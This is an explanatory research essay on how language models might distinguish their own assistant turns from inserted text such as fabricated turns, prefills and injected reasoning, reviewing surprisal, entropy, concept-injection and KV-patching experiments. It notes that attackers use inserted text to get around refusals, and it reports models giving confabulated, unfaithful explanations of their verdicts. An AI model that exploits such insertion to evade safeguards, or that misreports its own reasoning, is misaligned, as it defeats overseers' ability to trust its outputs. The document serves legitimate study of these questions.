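# How language models tell their own assistant turns from inserted text

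## How a conversation reaches the model, and why it carries no record of authorship

A chat model is a language model trained to reply as an assistant in a dialogue. It stores nothing between replies, so each time a user adds a message, the surrounding software sends it the whole conversation again. The model's earlier replies appear there as text labeled as its output, and each labeled stretch is called an assistant turn. The label does not prove that the model wrote the text, because anyone who controls the raw input can write an assistant turn from scratch, edit a genuine one, or begin a reply for the model to finish. Text added in any of these ways is called inserted text.

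Developers insert text to force an answer into a fixed format, evaluators do it to put a model in situations it would seldom reach by itself, and attackers do it to get around refusals. In each case it matters whether the model can tell inserted text from its own, which depends first on the input the model receives.

### From a list of messages to one sequence of tokens

Suppose a user asks "What's 2+2?" and the model answers "4." The chat program stores this as a list of two messages, each with a role (user, assistant, or system for standing instructions) and content. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains the Transformers software library, describes the next steps. A chat template, which is formatting code that comes with the model, joins the messages into one string and adds control tokens that mark who is speaking and where messages end. A tokenizer then splits the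 string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer, so the model receives only integers.

The markers are a convention that a model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts brackets around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B labels every speaker. Each would do much worse with the wrong markers. OpenAI's harmony format, used by its open-weight gpt-oss models, has five roles and also marks assistant messages with a channel that separates reasoning from the final answer.

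Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) prints the token integers for this exchange in a small Qwen2.5 model. The two messages become 40 tokens, about half of which belong to a default system message that the template adds automatically. The assistant's "4." becomes 19 and 13, followed by the end-of-message marker. This answer is part of a code example and was not generated by the model. A few lines later, the article lists the tokens for the same reply as the model would generate it, and they are the same three tokens.

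Commercial interfaces work the same way. By default, a program that calls Anthropic's Claude models sends the full history with every request, and Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude. A beta feature lets the server keep the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

### Where inserted text enters

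A fabricated turn is a complete earlier assistant message that the model did not produce. In the same example, the program adds "5." under the assistant role after the original question, then adds a new user message such as "What about 9 / 2?". The template ends the false answer with the same marker it uses for a real one, and the model begins a new turn after the new question.

A prefill is an unfinished assistant message that begins the model's current response. The message list ends with this text, perhaps "The answer is", and the software omits the end-of-message marker so that the model's next token continues the sentence.

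A program can also insert text into a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) points out that this reasoning is ordinary text between special marker tokens. If a program starts the block with, for example, a sentence about simple addition and leaves it open, the model will continue reasoning from there. According to Hugging Face's guide, the block stays open if the prefill is in the reasoning field, but a prefill in the answer field closes it before generation starts.

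*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these. The team inserted reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, and did the same with the first 25 or so words of an answer. In a separate condition, they wrote a whole false turn followed by a fixed request for a final answer. Some closed models do not accept inserted reasoning, so for those the team wrote an opening thinking tag into the visible response. They acknowledge that this is not equivalent to native hidden reasoning.

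Even when no one has tampered with the conversation, an assistant turn often begins with tokens that the model did not sample. The template usually writes the marker that opens the turn. Ronacher describes inference software that also writes the token that opens the thinking block and, if the user has switched thinking off, immediately closes the block.

### What the model computes from the tokens

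A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. For a prompt $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and a continuation $c_1,\dots,c_n$, these probabilities multiply, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, set out:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid p_1,\dots,p_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i \mid p_1,\dots,p_m,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

To generate a reply, the software draws one token at random from this distribution (sampling), appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Text the model produces this way is called on-policy, and text from any other source is called off-policy.

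Nearly all chat models are transformers, which process the sequence through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model uses this vector to compute the probabilities for the next token. Attention moves information between positions. The model computes keys and values at each position for later positions to look up, and the software saves them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Researchers can intervene on both the residual stream and the KV cache. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) recorded activations from the residual stream and added vectors to it, and *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) overwrote entries in the KV cache.

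In a decoder-only transformer, the kind that chat models use, attention runs one way. A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_t^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

and at the bottom of the stack $h_t^{(0)}$ depends only on the token at position $t$ and its place in the sequence. Working upward layer by layer, every activation at position $t$ turns out to be a function of the tokens up to $t$ and of nothing else. The model computes its keys and values from those activations, so the same holds for the KV cache.

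### Why sampling leaves no mark

When the model generates the answer "4.", it computes a distribution after the opening of its turn, the sampler draws token 19, and the software feeds 19 back in as the next input. When a programmer inserts the same answer, the software also feeds in 19. The distribution just before it is the same in both cases, because the model computes a prediction at that position whether or not anyone uses it. The random draw happens outside the network and returns only the integer, so every entry in the cache is the same too.

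Now let someone ask the model whether it wrote the turn, and let $q$ be the probability that it answers "no", given the full sequence of tokens. Since $q$ depends only on those tokens, it is the same for the genuine conversation and for an exact copy. Balanced accuracy averages two rates, how often the model rejects inserted turns and how often it accepts genuine ones. Here it comes to

$$\tfrac12\,[\,q+(1-q)\,]=\tfrac12,$$

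which is a coin toss, however capable the model. A perfect imitation is therefore impossible to detect from the text. Producing one isn't even difficult: it is enough to sample a reply from the same model in the same context and paste it in. By the definition of Wang and colleagues, which asks whether the current model produced the text in the current interaction, that reply counts as inserted. Nor would it help the model to work a secret phrase into its replies, since whoever copies the reply copies the phrase.

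Most insertions are far from perfect. Let $P$ be the distribution of replies that the model would produce in a given context and $Q$ the distribution of replies that an outsider would insert there. The best balanced accuracy that any test on the tokens can reach is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|,$$

where the sum runs over all possible replies $y$. It equals one half when the two distributions coincide and one when they do not overlap. What is left to detect, then, is a mismatch between the tokens in the turn and what the model would have said. Lindsey comes to the same point from the side of mechanism. To disown a word, a model must in some way estimate how likely it was to produce it, and it could do that by working out afresh what it would have said or by consulting the traces of a prediction that it had already computed. Those traces are no private record of authorship,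 because the model leaves them in front of inserted text as well.

The argument rests on the assumption that the weights are the same and that nobody has altered the activations. Lindsey's concept injection technique deliberately violates the second condition by adding to the activations a vector that represents a known concept. Rounding errors can also differ slightly between text processed in bulk and text generated token by token, but these differences count as noise here.

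### Where real transcripts depart from the ideal case

The argument concerns tokens, and two conversations that look the same on a screen may consist of different tokens. A tokenizer splits each string in one standard way, but many different token sequences decode to the same string, as LMSYS (2026) explains in a post on multi-turn training.

A prefill that stops in the middle of a word can greatly distort the probabilities a model assigns to the text that follows. Xu and colleagues tested a small Llama 3.2 model on the phrase "natural language processing". With the standard token split, the phrase has a probability of $4.77\times10^{-8}$. If the prompt ends at "processin" and the final "g" follows as a separate token, the probability is $1.58\times10^{-15}$, about thirty million times lower. "Processing" appeared in the training data only as a single token, so the fragments "process" and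 "in" count as evidence that no "g" is coming. English prefills avoid the problem if they end on a whole word with no space after it. The problem is harder to avoid in Chinese, where between 14 and 25 percent of word boundaries fall inside a token, and in code, where most tokenizers merge more than half of the boundaries after punctuation. Xu and colleagues measured only the distortion in the probabilities, not whether a model uses it to identify a prefill.

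The same looseness can change the tokens in a model's genuine turns. A model may sample "he" and then "llo" where the standard split has "hello" as one token. If the client stores the reply as text and sends it back, the model reads a token it never sampled. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of the inference program vLLM, calls this retokenization drift.

Software leaves other traces. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's assistant messages when it reloaded them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a reason for its judgment about authorship. Correct handling also changes the record. A gpt-oss model ends its answer with a special stop token, and OpenAI instructs developers to replace it with the ordinary end-of-message token before they store the turn. The genuine turn in the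 history therefore differs by one token from the turn the model generated.

Missing reasoning is probably the largest difference between the context in which a model writes a turn and the context in which it later reads it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the reasoning through tool calls and drop it once the model has given its final answer. For Claude, the handling of earlier thinking depends on the model, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Coding agents go further and replace dozens of old turns with a short summary when space runs out. When the reasoning is dropped, the model has sampled an answer $a$ from $P(a \mid \text{question, reasoning})$ but later reads it in a context where only $P(a \mid \text{question})$ is available. This hardly matters for 2+2, but the right answer to the product of two nine-digit numbers is nearly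 certain after the working and nearly unpredictable without it, so a genuine turn can look as foreign as an inserted one.

None of this records in the text who wrote it. A provider can keep such a record outside the text. For example, Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation describes a signature that the API checks when a client sends a thinking block back.

### Produced, would have produced, endorses

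"Did you write that?" can ask whether the model produced the text, whether it would have produced it, or whether it endorses it. The answers can differ even for 2+2. If someone else inserts "4" into the model's turn, the model didn't produce that answer, even if it would have done so and endorses it.

| Text in the assistant turn | Produced it? | Would have produced it? | Endorses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
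| "4.", typed by a programmer | No | Yes | Yes |
| "5.", sampled by an unlucky draw | Yes | Very rarely | No |
| "The sum, dear reader, is four.", typed by a programmer | No | Hardly | Yes |
| "5.", typed by a programmer | No | Very rarely | No |

A model's probabilities for a text are direct evidence of whether it would have produced that text. Whether it endorses the text is a judgment about content, which it can make just as well about someone else's words. Nothing in the conversation directly shows whether the model actually produced the text. The model can only infer this from how well the text fits its own distribution, how well it fits an outsider's, and how common insertions are. The two rows with "5." show the limit of that inference, because they contain the same tokens and differ only in their history.

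Experiments differ in what they test. Wang and colleagues measured detection by asking models whether any earlier assistant content was inserted, which is a question about who produced the text. They also measured resistance, meaning that the model moves away from the course set by the inserted text, which it can do simply because it disagrees. Lindsey asked whether a word was intended or an accident, which is closer to asking what the model would have said. The difference is clearest with harmful text, where a model that backs away may only be refusing the content, so Wang and colleagues built their main test from trivial preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters.

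## Surprisal of inserted text

A model's own probabilities measure, token by token, how far a turn departs from what the model would have said. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$S_t=-\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61. Since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add.

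High surprisal alone doesn't make a token foreign. After "My favourite colour is", several words are plausible, so whichever one the model samples will have had a fairly low probability. Entropy is the amount of surprisal to expect at a position:

$$H_t=-\sum_v P(v\mid x_{<t})\,\ln P(v\mid x_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the sampler draws from exactly this distribution, token $v$ comes up a fraction $P(v)$ of the time and brings a surprisal of $-\ln P(v)$, so the average surprisal is $H_t$. This is true at every position, whatever came before. The excess $S_t-H_t$ therefore averages zero over a model's own samples, and in a long text its mean per token gets close to zero. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves this for language models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, checked it on replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct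 and found that the two averages tracked each other closely, with much of the scatter disappearing over the first ten tokens.

The result requires sampling at temperature 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution before the draw, and one above 1 flattens it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy is 0.61 nats, but always choosing the likelier token gives a surprisal of 0.36 nats every time. A genuine reply sampled at low temperature is therefore less surprising than the model's entropy would suggest.

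Now let an outsider choose the token from a different distribution $Q$. The average excess becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S_t]-H(P)=D(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)-H(P),$$

where $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The mismatch pushes the excess up, but an outsider who writes more predictably than the model can pull it back to zero or below. Excess surprisal catches words the model would hardly have chosen and can miss text that is merely a little too ordinary.

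Training also affects how well the measure works. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared models' entropy over their own generations with their average surprisal on human text. In base models, which have had no chat training, the entropy was higher, and the gap grew as the generation went on. By this measure, human text is less surprising to a base model than its own text. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the generations and raised the surprisal of human text, enough to reverse the order in the largest models. High surprisal therefore makes more sense as a sign of inserted text in a chat model than in a base model.

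### A worked example

Suppose someone inserts four tokens into a model's turn. The probabilities and entropies below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.8 | −0.11 |
| Second | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.5 | 4.11 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| Total, before rounding | | 6.32 | 2.60 | 3.72 |

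The second token's excess is larger than the total excess. The third token had a lower probability than the first, but its excess is close to zero because the model's probabilities were more spread out at that point.

An excess of 3.72 nats doesn't prove that someone inserted the text, since a sampler sometimes draws a token with a probability of 0.01. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the outsider was to write that token. Suppose the outsider would have chosen it with probability 0.3 and the other three tokens with the same probabilities as the model. The four tokens are then 30 times more likely if the outsider inserted them than if the model sampled them. If one turn in a hundred is inserted, the odds of insertion rise from 1:99 to 30:99, or a probability of about 23 percent.

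The best possible test uses this ratio of probabilities, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) explains for the related problem of telling machine text from human text. A model's own surprisal gives only the probability that the model would have written the text. The model also has to estimate how probable the text would be if someone had inserted it, which requires some idea of what people insert.

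### Short and predictable insertions

A prefill such as "The answer is" is hard to identify because the ratio is close to 1. If the model would begin that way 60 percent of the time and the outsider does so 90 percent of the time, the words are only 1.5 times more likely if the text was inserted. If one turn in a hundred is inserted, seeing these words raises the probability of insertion from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. Measuring surprisal more accurately would not help, because the words carry almost no information about where they came from.

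More text usually makes the source easier to identify. Chakraborty and colleagues measure the difference between two sources by their total variation distance, the same $\tfrac12\sum_y|P(y)-Q(y)|$ that limits balanced accuracy. At a distance of 0.1, even the best detector would rank a random machine text above a random human text only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With more independent samples from the same source, that rate approaches 100 percent. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance roughly quadruples it. A model that reads one short prefill has a single small sample, and the tokens in it are not independent.

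Long insertions add a complication, because a model that has read several lines in one style starts to predict more of that style. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. He then fed each answer back under a plain assistant prompt and recorded the surprisal. Over the first 20 tokens, the running average was two to three times as high as under the original role prompt, but by token 80 the difference had shrunk considerably.

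Part of that decline comes from the running average, which dilutes an early difference as tokens accumulate. The first token's surprisal also looks suspicious, at 15 to 22 nats even under the matching prompt. G. attributes this to high entropy at the start of a reply, but Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its entropy can't exceed 11.8 nats. A mismatch in how the experiment joined the answer to the prompt seems a more likely cause.

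### How a model's entropy changes with the author

Surprisal describes the token that has just arrived, whereas G. and Lindsey mostly measured the entropy of the model's next prediction as it reads a text. Their main result is that this entropy is three to four times lower on on-policy text than on off-policy text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages.

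The web pages in that contrast also lack chat formatting and cover other subjects. A second experiment removes most of these differences. The team gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to the same 20 questions (such as "How do vaccines work?") from itself and from four other chat models: Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. They presented each answer as an assistant turn, as a user turn and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant turn. The corresponding base model's entropy on the same answers was nearly the same regardless of which model had written them.

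G. and Lindsey repeated the test with all five models as both writers and readers, to check whether Llama simply writes unusually predictable prose. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's prose were the easiest for every reader to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The advantage grows with model size. Models of around 2 billion parameters have almost no advantage, and some small models have slightly higher entropy on their own text. The advantage increases through the 8-billion and 30-billion classes and reaches 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. According to the abstract, the three-to-fourfold difference holds across size classes, but that cannot apply to this more careful comparison, because the smallest models have practically no advantage in it.

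### What training adds

The developers of OLMo-3 32B released a checkpoint after each training stage, so the stages can be compared. G. and Lindsey had every checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five other models.

| Checkpoint | What the stage trains on | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Predicting general text | No real difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example answers | Lower in assistant turns, higher in the other two formats |
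| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Lower in all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The model's own attempts, scored by automatic checks | Lower still, with the largest change outside assistant turns |

Surprisingly, the effect appears before RLVR. SFT and DPO are off-policy here, so the model doesn't need to train on its own output to acquire the advantage. However, each checkpoint reads its own text, so both the writer and the reader change from row to row. A training stage could widen the gap just by making the model's prose more uniform.

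Post-training certainly makes a model's output more predictable. Yang and colleagues express entropy as a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In one published training pipeline, SFT reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35 on a story-writing task, and DPO then reduced it to 2.17. SFT doesn't always have the larger effect. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent, but in the 13-billion version, SFT reduced it by 14.9 percent and DPO by 25.6 percent. These figures measure how predictable a model's generations become overall, not whether the model treats its own text differently from other text.

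G. and Lindsey used personas to test whether the advantage is limited to the default assistant. They instructed all five models to speak as a pirate, then as a scientist, and each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They also had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write under eight personas and read the results under each of them. Entropy was lower when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The base model showed a much weaker pattern. So the advantage extends to other characters, though it is greatest for the default assistant, which post-training shaped most. G. and Lindsey suggest that both the likelihood of a text and the model's familiarity with it contribute to the advantage.

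### From a surprising token to an uncertain prediction

It isn't obvious why foreign text should raise the entropy of the next prediction. A surprising word could just as well narrow the possibilities, as an unusual name often does. To measure the effect directly, G. and Lindsey held a context fixed, appended one token and recorded how the entropy changed. They repeated this with twenty tokens from different ranks of the model's distribution, from the likeliest to quite unlikely ones. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $S$ its surprisal and $H'$ the entropy after it, the results roughly follow a straight line:

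$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

The slope $a$, which measures sensitivity to relative excess surprisal, was similar in three conditions: the chat model at the start of a reply, the chat model reading web text, and the base model reading the same web text. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero for both models on web text and strongly negative under chat formatting.

In the worked example, the second token had an entropy of 0.5 and a surprisal of 4.61, so its relative excess is 8.2. With the made-up values $a=0.1$ and $\beta=-0.3$, the entropy then rises by 52 percent to 0.76. If the token's surprisal had equaled its entropy, the first term would be zero and the entropy would fall to 0.35. With $\beta=0$, as on web text, such a token would leave the entropy unchanged.

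The relation helps explain several results about how entropy changes over a long text. With the intercept near zero, sampling at temperature 1 should keep entropy about level, while a lower temperature should reduce it, because the sampler then picks tokens that are less surprising than expected. G. and Lindsey saw both in the base model, and they saw entropy rise at high temperature. Yang and colleagues also found a decline in base models, but they cut off the least likely tenth of the probability mass before sampling, which also removes surprising tokens. Cao and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and found a gradual rise, which they attribute to accumulating errors.

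The chat measurement is limited, though, because it covers only 20 prompts, all at the start of the reply. A reply may become predictable quickly after its first word for reasons specific to openings, so the negative intercept might not persist in the middle of a long answer. Dividing both sides by $H$ can also make the points lie closer to a line when the fit pools contexts with very different entropies, so the changes within a fixed context are better evidence.

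Intervening inside the network gives stronger evidence. G. and Lindsey sorted the residual-stream activations of Llama-3.1-70B by the surprisal of the incoming token and averaged them in bins. The averages form a curve ordered from low surprisal to high. They then steered the model along this curve by adding a vector, in layers 0 to 39 of 80, that moved the activations toward one of the averages. Moving toward high surprisal raised the output entropy, and moving toward low surprisal lowered it. General damage to the network would be unlikely to lower the entropy, so the surprisal representation does seem to have a causal effect on the output.

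The model also represents its output entropy, but steering along that representation had almost no effect. Steering across a range of 0.93 nats moved the entropy by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. This test pushed three times as hard as the surprisal test, but in only 17 layers. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how surprisal changes the output. One candidate for the last step is a group of "entropy neurons" that researchers had found earlier in GPT-2. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes how these neurons affect the spread of the output distribution, although they interact little with the part of the network that converts activations into token scores.

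The curves for on-policy chat text and for web text lie in almost perpendicular directions of activation space. To rule out formatting as the cause, G. and Lindsey kept the chat model and its template and replaced only the assistant turns with text from a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for the model's own turns and the inserted turns were nearly as far apart. It is less clear whether the curves keep their shape, because the paper's main text and appendix give quite different similarity scores. The difference in direction suggests that the network processes its own turns differently from inserted ones, though part of the difference may come from the lower quality of a 3-billion-parameter model's replies.

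### Does low entropy amount to self-recognition?

G. and Lindsey interpret the lower entropy as implicit recognition of the model's own output. But a model can predict text extremely well without having written it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) showed that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost verbatim from its first few words. They count a 50-token passage as extracted if the model would continue with exactly those tokens at least once in a thousand tries, which corresponds to an average probability of about 87 percent per token. The surprisal of the whole passage is then at most 6.9 nats, hardly more than that of the four tokens in the worked example. If someone pastes such a passage into an assistant turn, its surprisal will give little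 sign that the model didn't write it.

The chat model can still deny having written low-entropy text. When G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various texts, it gave "me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence summaries. The probability was almost zero for memorized passages such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, although the model's entropy on them was very low. It can presumably recognize these passages by their content. It gave "me" about the same probability for summaries by its base model and off-policy summaries by instruction-tuned models as for its own. Low entropy is therefore not enough to make the model claim a text, and its answers reflect whether it could have written the text more than whether it did.

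Representations of entropy influence a model's claims about which text it wrote. G. steered the early layers along an entropy direction while the model judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 by humans. Steering toward low entropy at every position made it claim nearly all of them, and steering toward high entropy made it disown nearly all. When he steered only the tokens of the summary, the model disowned its own summaries in both directions. Steering only the text before the summary had a large effect in the expected direction. If the model relied only on how predictable the summary was, the summary's tokens should have mattered most. G. and Lindsey also studied explicit reports of prefills, which depend on a different mechanism, a comparison with the topic the model had settled on.

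High entropy doesn't identify another author either. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and chat models, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model kept writing. Unexpected information from the environment also raised it in a simple agent task. A bigger problem for a detector based on entropy is that inserted text can make the model more certain. When Yang and colleagues used the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct to supply single words wherever the base Llama-3-70B was uncertain, the base model's branching factor dropped.

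Low surprisal could explain much of the evidence without requiring the model to represent the text as its own. Post-training makes a model confident about text in assistant turns, so its own replies contain few surprising tokens. Having few surprising tokens leads to low entropy through a mechanism that the base model already has, and each confident prediction makes the next one easier. G. and Lindsey propose a similar cascade to explain why off-policy training is sufficient. The five-model comparison can't exclude this explanation because it doesn't match the texts for surprisal. A stricter test would compare the model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on another model's answers that are equally predictable to it.

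The perpendicular directions in activation space are harder to explain this way, but that result comes from Llama-3.1-70B alone, as do the fitted relation and the steering tests. The comparisons across models and training stages are broader, but G. and Lindsey acknowledge that all the models are well behind the frontier and that the prompts are simple. They didn't test agents, whose context alternates between the model's own words and long stretches of tool output and files. In an agent's context, a rise in entropy could come from a fabricated turn or an ordinary error message.

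## Comparing an output with a stored intention

A model's entropy shifts as it reads, whether or not anyone asks about authorship. But to answer "Did you mean to say that?", the model has to make a judgment. It can either recompute what it would have said or check its intention, which here means the representation of the output that it formed before the output appeared.

The KV cache lets a model consult an earlier intention. Suppose a user writes a sentence about a train journey and asks for the first word that comes to mind, and someone inserts "bread" as the reply. While reading the user's message, the model may already have formed a representation of a likelier answer, such as "ticket". The keys and values for that message stay in the cache. When the user later asks about "bread", the model can look up its earlier prediction instead of producing it again.

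In an ordinary conversation, both methods should give the same result, because the model computes the intention from the same input. An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing the intention while leaving the text unchanged. Even then, the distinction between the methods isn't sharp, since the model can attend to anything from early representations of single words to late representations of a nearly finished answer.

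### The forced-word experiment

In work first released in October 2025, Lindsey gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word. In the next user message, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

He then used concept injection to supply the missing intention. The experimenter first records the activations $a_c$ on a prompt that brings up the concept and subtracts the activations $a_0$ on a neutral prompt. The difference $v_c$ is the concept vector, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer with strength $\alpha$:

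$$v_c=a_c-a_0,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v_c.$$

The tokens don't change. Lindsey took his vectors from contexts in which the model was about to talk about the concept, so adding one plausibly resembles giving the model an intention to say the word.

When the vector for "bread" was added to the tokens of the sentence before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In that example it found its reason bizarre and backed down, but in another it confidently defended a more plausible reason.

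Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentences and forced words and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer disavowed the word. Disavowals fell significantly when the injected concept matched the forced word. Trials in which the model first accepted the word and then retracted its acceptance did not count as disavowals, which may make the effect look somewhat larger than it would under a stricter count.

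One control injected a random other concept into the same tokens to test whether any disturbance would make the model more likely to accept the forced word. The matching concept had a larger effect. Another control injected the matching concept into the later question, after the forced word, and had no similar effect. If the injection only made "bread" seem more agreeable at the moment of judgment, this later injection should have worked at least as well. Lindsey also checked how often the model could still copy out the sentence under injection, in case the vector was overwriting what the model had read.

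In Opus 4.1, the effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network. It was absent at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, where the model was best at noticing injected concepts in other experiments. The two abilities therefore seem to use different mechanisms.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions among the nine production models, though many of the others showed some. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest reduction at any layer and strength, measured against whichever of the two baselines had fewer disavowals. This baseline is strict, but picking the best of many settings favors larger effects. With 50 pairs, one trial changes the result by two percentage points, so small effects in the weaker models could be partly chance. Post-training also matters. Across the introspection experiments as a whole, some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions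 trained to avoid refusals did better.

The result shows that the model doesn't recompute its answer from the words alone, because the words didn't change. It doesn't quite establish that the model stores a plan, because the injected vector also changes the representation of the sentence, and a model that worked out its answer afresh from that representation might also arrive at "bread". The result also doesn't distinguish an intention from surprisal. Positions after the sentence, including the one that predicts the forced word, attend to the altered activations, so the injection probably makes "bread" less surprising.

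The question also limits what the experiment measures. "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" leaves out the possibility that somebody else wrote the text, so a model that answers "accident" has disavowed the word without detecting the insertion.

### A topic chosen before the answer begins

G. and Lindsey studied longer answers, in which the intention is a topic rather than a word. They wrote eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair leaves the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other names it, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens.

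G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open prompt at temperature 1, from both the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-70B. In all eight domains, the chat model named fewer distinct topics and gave its most common topic more often. They call the spread over topics semantic entropy. The formula is the same as for token entropy, with each topic's share of the answers as its probability. In an invented example, a model that picks one food 48 times and another twice has a semantic entropy of 0.17 nats, while a model that divides its answers evenly among ten foods has 2.30 nats.

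The paper concludes that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token. The samples show that the prompt almost determines the topic, but they don't show where the network represents that choice, or whether it does so before it starts to write.

The next test violated the commitment. The team took the model's own opening to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and placed it after each prompt in the pair. After "Describe haggis", these words are what the model would have said. After "Think of a food", they usually push it away from the food it would have chosen. They then measured the entropy over tokens 6 to 300 in ten generations per condition. In every domain, the chat model's entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open prompt. (One sentence in the paper has the conditions the other way round, but the chart's caption and the later discussion agree on this direction.)

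The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down the many answers it could have given. The prefill was the same in both conditions but the prompt wasn't, so the open request might by itself have led to less predictable answers. The base model's result makes this explanation less likely. A closer comparison would keep the open prompt and use two prefills, one about the model's favorite food and one about haggis.

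### Swapping the question behind the answer

G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to report explicitly whether it had noticed a prefill, since higher entropy is not such a report. They told the model that there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the question, examine its answer for signs of a prefill and then say whether the response had been prefilled.

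They then used KV patching to change what the model could look up without changing the visible conversation. This method overwrites the cached keys and values at the user's message with those from the paired prompt. Each entry has a counterpart because the token counts are equal. The team patched in two directions.

| Aim | Answer in the conversation | Patch | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
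| Create a false report | The model's free answer to "Think of a food" | Entries from "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Suppress a correct report | "Haggis is", inserted after "Think of a food" | Entries from "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The patch produced false reports in all eight domains for at least one of the starting times tested, and in five of them when it began at the first token of the answer. To test the opposite direction, G. and Lindsey used the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Before the patch, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

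The model's stated reasons are a poor guide to how it reached its verdict. In one transcript with a real prefill, the model, which had been instructed to look for changes of style, remarked that its first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Patching shows that its verdict depends on how the answer relates to the stored question. The model's explanation left this out, just as Opus 4.1's account of why it had thought of bread left out the injection.

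### Why the verdict doesn't come from surprisal

The patch works even if it starts only after the answer is complete, when the model begins its analysis. By then, the model has processed the whole answer with the original question in its cache, so the patch can't change the surprisal of any word or the activations at the answer's positions. If the model based its verdict on a record of how surprising the answer had been, the patch would have no effect on it. But the verdict changes, so the model must look back at the user's message and make a comparison when it judges the answer.

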